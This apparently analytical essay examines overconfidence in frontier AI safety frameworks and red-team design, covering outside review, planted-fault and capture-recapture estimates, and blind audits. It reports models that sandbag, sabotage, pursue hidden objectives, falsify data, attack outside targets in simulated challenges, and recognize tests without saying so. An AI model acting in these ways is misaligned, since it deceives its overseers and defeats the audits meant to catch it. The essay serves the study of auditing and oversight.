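The companies' voluntary frameworks affect the law as well as the companies' own decisions. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, among other rules.

| Document | Requirements that could limit overconfidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months, with evidence on safeguards and a review of some past decisions | Outside review is compulsory only in some cases |
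| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development at Critical | OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Early-warning tests with a safety margin, and a safety case at critical levels | Outside experts take part only "as needed" |
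| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Risk estimates, outside evaluation in most cases, and a statement of when the safety argument would stop holding | Estimates may be purely qualitative |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | Companies choose their own methods |

None of these documents appears to require staff to record probabilities before an evaluation and score them afterwards, though this would be one of the easiest changes to make. The EU code comes closest. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. However, these forecasts are about how capable models will become, not whether safeguards will work.

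Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. When there is an outside review, reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. The timing matters because accountability improved predictions in Tetlock and Kim's experiment only when people knew they would be held accountable before they saw the evidence. Staff who expect a review may benefit even if it comes late, but they can't always know whether there will be one.

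One trigger for compulsory outside review depends on whether a report covers a "highly capable" model, and it is unclear whether the next report will. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress. The requirement for outside review may depend on whether Anthropic applies the threshold to the model or to the company's progress.

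In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, the company still used the old version to classify its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

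Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". When it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers, among other things, how often related harms have happened before, which is a form of reference class. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, calls the update an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

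California's SB 53 bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule targets deception, whereas an engineer with an illusion of control sincerely believes what they say. The law may help more by requiring companies to report serious incidents to the state, because the reports create a record that others can use to estimate risk.

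### What the procedures cost

Outside reviewers are less attached to a system than its builders, but they also know less about it. They may not know which tests the team skipped, and they depend on the company for logs and access. A lab can ask insiders and outsiders for separate written estimates, then have them explain the largest differences. Only averaging the estimates may dilute knowledge that only one group had.

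Safeguards and delays are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might release models on different schedules because they disagreed about pausing, just as both were preparing to go public. At the time, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't prove that the August judgment was overconfident, because the models had changed in the meantime.

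Delay can also make other people less safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders a brief chance to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them widely, and other organizations can't use a model to fix their software if it stays inside the company. Anthropic has argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Both companies profit from releasing models, which is a reason to examine these arguments closely but doesn't make them false.

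A correction for overconfidence can also go too far. Suppose a company holds back any model with more than a 5% chance of serious failure, and its staff correctly put the chance at 4%. If executives double every estimate to allow for optimism, they will hold back a model that meets their own standard. Vetoes can also block safe work. If three leaders can each veto a training run, and each wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs independently of the others, together they will stop about 27% of safe runs.

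A uniform discount is especially risky if developers underrate their strong safeguards and overrate their weak ones, as noisy evidence would lead them to do. In the earlier example, engineers estimated that a network block stops 79% of attempts when it really stops 99%, and that honesty training prevents 26% of lies when it really prevents 10%. Cutting both estimates by a tenth gives 71% and 23%, which makes the second slightly more accurate but the first less accurate. A lab with a record of scored predictions could instead correct each kind of judgment by the error it has measured for that kind.

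## What the evidence implies for red-team design

A red team tries to find failures in a system by acting as an adversary or critic. It can correct a developer's overconfidence directly, because one working attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw. But a red team that finds little can also make a developer more overconfident, because its report looks the same whether the system has few faults or the team searched too briefly or in the wrong places.

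Defenses that their authors judged strong have often failed when independent researchers tested them. Published failures are a biased sample, but they are a good reason not to let authors do all the testing.

### How a developer can produce a clean result

A developer who decides when testing ends can get a clean result from a faulty system. Suppose a red team finds one serious fault a week on average. The developer repairs each one, but so many remain that the rate doesn't change. The chance of a week with no findings is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the developer keeps testing until the first clean week, the chance of getting one within four weeks is

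1 − (1 − 0.37)⁴ ≈ 84%

The developer would then probably credit the repairs, as people in the repeated-trial experiments credited a useless drug. The developer would avoid this mistake by setting the length of the test in advance and reporting the results from every week.

The red team should also be free to test anything that the company's safety argument relies on. A team asked to attack only a model's filter won't report a hole in the sandbox, and the attack on Hugging Face began with holes in a sandbox. If the company has to rule out a target, the report can list it so that executives don't assume the team tested it.

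Access is often limited too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had high-volume access with the model's written reasoning visible for two of those days. Apollo couldn't read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison.

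Before testing starts, the developer can also write down how many serious faults it expects and what result would make it delay a release. A written threshold doesn't stop people from relaxing their standard, as NASA did with cracked turbine blades, but it makes the change obvious. The developer can score its fault forecasts along with its other predictions.

#### Who chooses and pays the testers

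Outside testers have a reason to please a company that may hire them again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

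The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's intentions. Still, AI companies could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else pick the testers. Paying a bonus for each fault could lead testers to fill their reports with trivial or doubtful findings.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

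A company can ask an employee to argue against a release as a devil's advocate, or find someone who really opposes it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled the experiments on assigned critics. These experiments typically gave some people only an expert's recommendation and others a critique of it as well. Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they also had the devil's advocate's critique. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research as showing a similar benefit for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative.

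An assigned critic may be especially useful when knowledge is scattered across a team. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team member had a different clue, and the team needed all the clues to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict than teams that discussed the problem freely. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in July 2026, when different people knew of different warnings about the company's test agents.

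The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has doubted the value of devil's advocates for years. She describes her first experiment on them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favored a low amount, but the researchers scripted the messages each person received from the others. In some groups, one of the supposed members argued for a high amount. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere and others believed the experimenter had asked for the dissent. Those who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in support of their original view.

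Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would work better if people knew what she really believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every group. Even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, her group produced no more or better solutions than groups with other kinds of devil's advocate. Only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of solutions.

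These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. He compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, so an assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether people reached the right decision. But her first experiment suggests a risk that executives at AI companies could hear out a devil's advocate, think of replies and end up surer than before.

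Nemeth extends her doubts to red teams, since their members are also playing a role. This objection is weaker when the team produces a working attack. If a tester gets a model to leave its sandbox, it doesn't matter whether she privately thought the sandbox was secure. It is stronger when the critic can only argue, as with the dissent reports OpenAI has proposed for its training runs. A company could assign those reports to employees who already doubt the safety case. The Catholic Church did something similar when it considered making Mother Teresa a saint. It had abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983, but it invited one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her.

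### Estimating what a red team missed

A lab can estimate how many faults a red team missed by planting some faults itself. Suppose it hides 20 faults in a test copy of a system. The red team finds 12 of them, along with 9 real faults that nobody knew about. The team found 60% of the planted faults, so if the real ones are equally easy to find, the 9 are about 60% of the total:

9 / (12/20) = 15

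There are therefore about 15 real faults, of which about 6 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the team's detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults anywhere from 11 to 25. Chance variation in how many real faults the team found widens the range further.

Planted faults are most useful when the team finds no real ones. Suppose two teams each report no real faults. Without planted faults, their reports would look equally reassuring, but one team found 12 of the 20 planted faults and the other found 2. If the system had four real faults, the first team would have had about a 3% chance of missing them all (0.4⁴), and the second about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Even with 28 real faults, the second team would have had about a 5% chance of finding none.

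The method assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones, and they often won't be. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, then had an AI agent investigate every model repeatedly. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a behavior involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A lab that found 9 real faults would estimate a total of about 10 if its planted faults were as easy to find as the first behavior, but about 34 if they were as hard to find as the second.

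The results also depended on how researchers planted the behavior. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80% of the behaviors that models had learned from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with behaviors learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger form of training against confessing. A lab that tests its red team only on planted faults that are easy to find will therefore overrate the team.

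Red teams can make planted faults more realistic by reusing real ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on checking computer proofs, describes how Briand and colleagues did this for software inspections. They put 15 to 29 defects back into each of four documents, using mistakes that had occurred during writing or come to light later. An AI lab could similarly put safeguard failures it has already fixed back into a test copy, provided the testers haven't heard about them.

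#### Comparing two teams

A lab can also make an estimate without planting anything, by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The lab knows about 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of these, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of the next catch are marked.

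The Chapman formula, which corrects the estimate for small samples, gives nearly the same answer:

(20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

Its 95% confidence interval extends up to about 36, so as many as 11 faults could remain.

The calculation allows one team to be better than the other, but it assumes that they search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If the system has another 30 faults that appear only after days of interaction, and both teams have a few hours, neither team will find them. The estimate will still be 30 when the true number is 60. Teams that use the same tools also tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low.

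The estimate can also be too high. If one team mostly tests hacking and the other mostly tests biology, they might share only 2 findings, and the formula would give 150. The estimate also rises if the person deciding which findings count as the same fault overlooks some matches. Overlooking two of the ten would raise it from 30 to 37.5.

More teams make it easier to notice that some faults are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between faults, between testers, or both. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Four separate red teams would be expensive, but a lab could have the members of one team work alone for the first few days and then compare the members' lists before they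 start to cooperate. No version of the method can count faults of a kind that nobody can find.

### Blind audits of AI models

Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors find planted problems in AI models. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to discover it. Human auditors can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent given the same problem found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent, which searched more broadly, found 7 of 10 behaviors planted in other models.

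Anthropic also used the hidden-objective game while developing the agent, so these results may be too favorable. But they suggest that many separate searches can find more than a single search can.

A harder exercise gave much worse results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell when a model was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the other three had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to cause false alarms. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then another 80 with training allowed. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

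| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the auditors were right about only one model, Oak, and wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The extra access let them catch Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying their best method on Yew, or on the type of task where Oak sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues think doing so would probably have corrected both errors. A developer who sets a short deadline could therefore get the wrong answer from competent auditors.

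In January 2026, Anthropic had much better results with models that did not try to hide their behavior. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly, putting the probability that each saboteur was one above 97%.

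The automated agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but those flags were lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. An executive who reads only the summary of a red team's work could miss a serious finding in the same way.

The two exercises differ mainly in how hard the planted problem was to see. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would catch a model that openly sabotaged the company. That conclusion is modest and reasonable, but it doesn't extend to a model that hid its intentions. The sandbagging exercise may have been harder than real audits, since its designers trained the models to fool the auditors. It also involved only one team of auditors, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

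Both exercises included harmless models, which are important because an auditor who calls every model dangerous will find every planted problem. Only false alarms on the harmless models can show that this auditor's warnings are uninformative.

### Whether red teamers overrate their own coverage

Red teamers could have an illusion of control over their search. They choose the attacks and see every success, but they don't see the faults they miss. The auditors' answers in the sandbagging exercise were clearly too confident. Their average Brier score was 0.63 after the first stage and 0.45 after the second, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every model. But five judgments are very few, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence. They had a reason to, because winning required a probability of at least 90% for each sandbagging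 model. The auditor in Anthropic's sabotage exercise was very confident about the saboteurs and was right.

Research suggests that people have trouble noticing what is missing from a list of possible failures. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people's diagrams omitted major causes. They should have assigned those cases to "other problems", but their estimates for that category were much too low. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. A red team working from a list of known attacks may likewise think the list covers nearly everything.

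A lab can test this by asking the team to estimate its detection rate before revealing which faults the lab planted. In the earlier example, the team found 9 real faults and 60% of the planted ones. If the team believed it had found 90% of the faults, it would conclude that only one real fault remained, when the better estimate is six. Over several exercises, the lab would learn how much to correct the team's estimates.

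### Models that recognize tests

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model detected that it was being tested. At one of the highest settings for reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Astra misbehaved very rarely, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, for example. But Apollo concluded that, given the test awareness and the short testing period, such low rates were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

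Suppose a red team gets 1,000 clean runs and the model recognized 411 of them as tests. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the other 589 runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. By the 3/n rule, this raises the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The larger worry is that a model may recognize tests without mentioning it. If it recognized all but 10 of the runs, the bound would be about 26%. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests and did not always mention it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

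OpenAI's best-looking result for Astra came from a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting but forbidden decoy nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives test awareness as one reason to doubt this evidence. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

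Another OpenAI test was closer to real work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence that Astra improved, although OpenAI couldn't exclude tasks where a model was aware of being tested but didn't mention it.

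A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected the environment was a simulation. If it attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt, these runs exaggerate the danger. The institute doesn't yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

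In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control. This seems too strong, because some tests still catch models misbehaving, and developers can investigate those failures. But the argument is a good reason to give clean results less weight than failures. A red team can also report how often the model mentioned being tested and compare that with ordinary use. Astra mentioned it in 9.6% of tasks in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models.

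### What independent testing costs

The sandbagging exercise took 240 person-hours of auditing, or about a week and a half for four people working full time, and that wasn't enough. A lab that waits for outside testers to finish may lose several weeks. It can save time by giving them an earlier version of the model, but their results will then be weaker evidence about the version it releases.

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it or lose a password. Having testers work on the company's own computers, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, reduces this risk but lets the company see what they are doing. A company may also have good reason to keep a successful attack secret until it has fixed the fault. It could agree in advance that the testers will publish the scope of the test, how long they had and the share of planted faults they found, and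 withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

Planted faults have to stay secret, and each set stops being useful once the testers have seen it. A lab that wants to keep measuring its red teams will need a steady supply of new faults or new testers, though AI auditors can start each test with no memory of earlier ones. For a minor update, one outside team and a few planted faults may be enough. The case for several teams and a longer test is much stronger before a lab gives a new model access to the lab's research computers.
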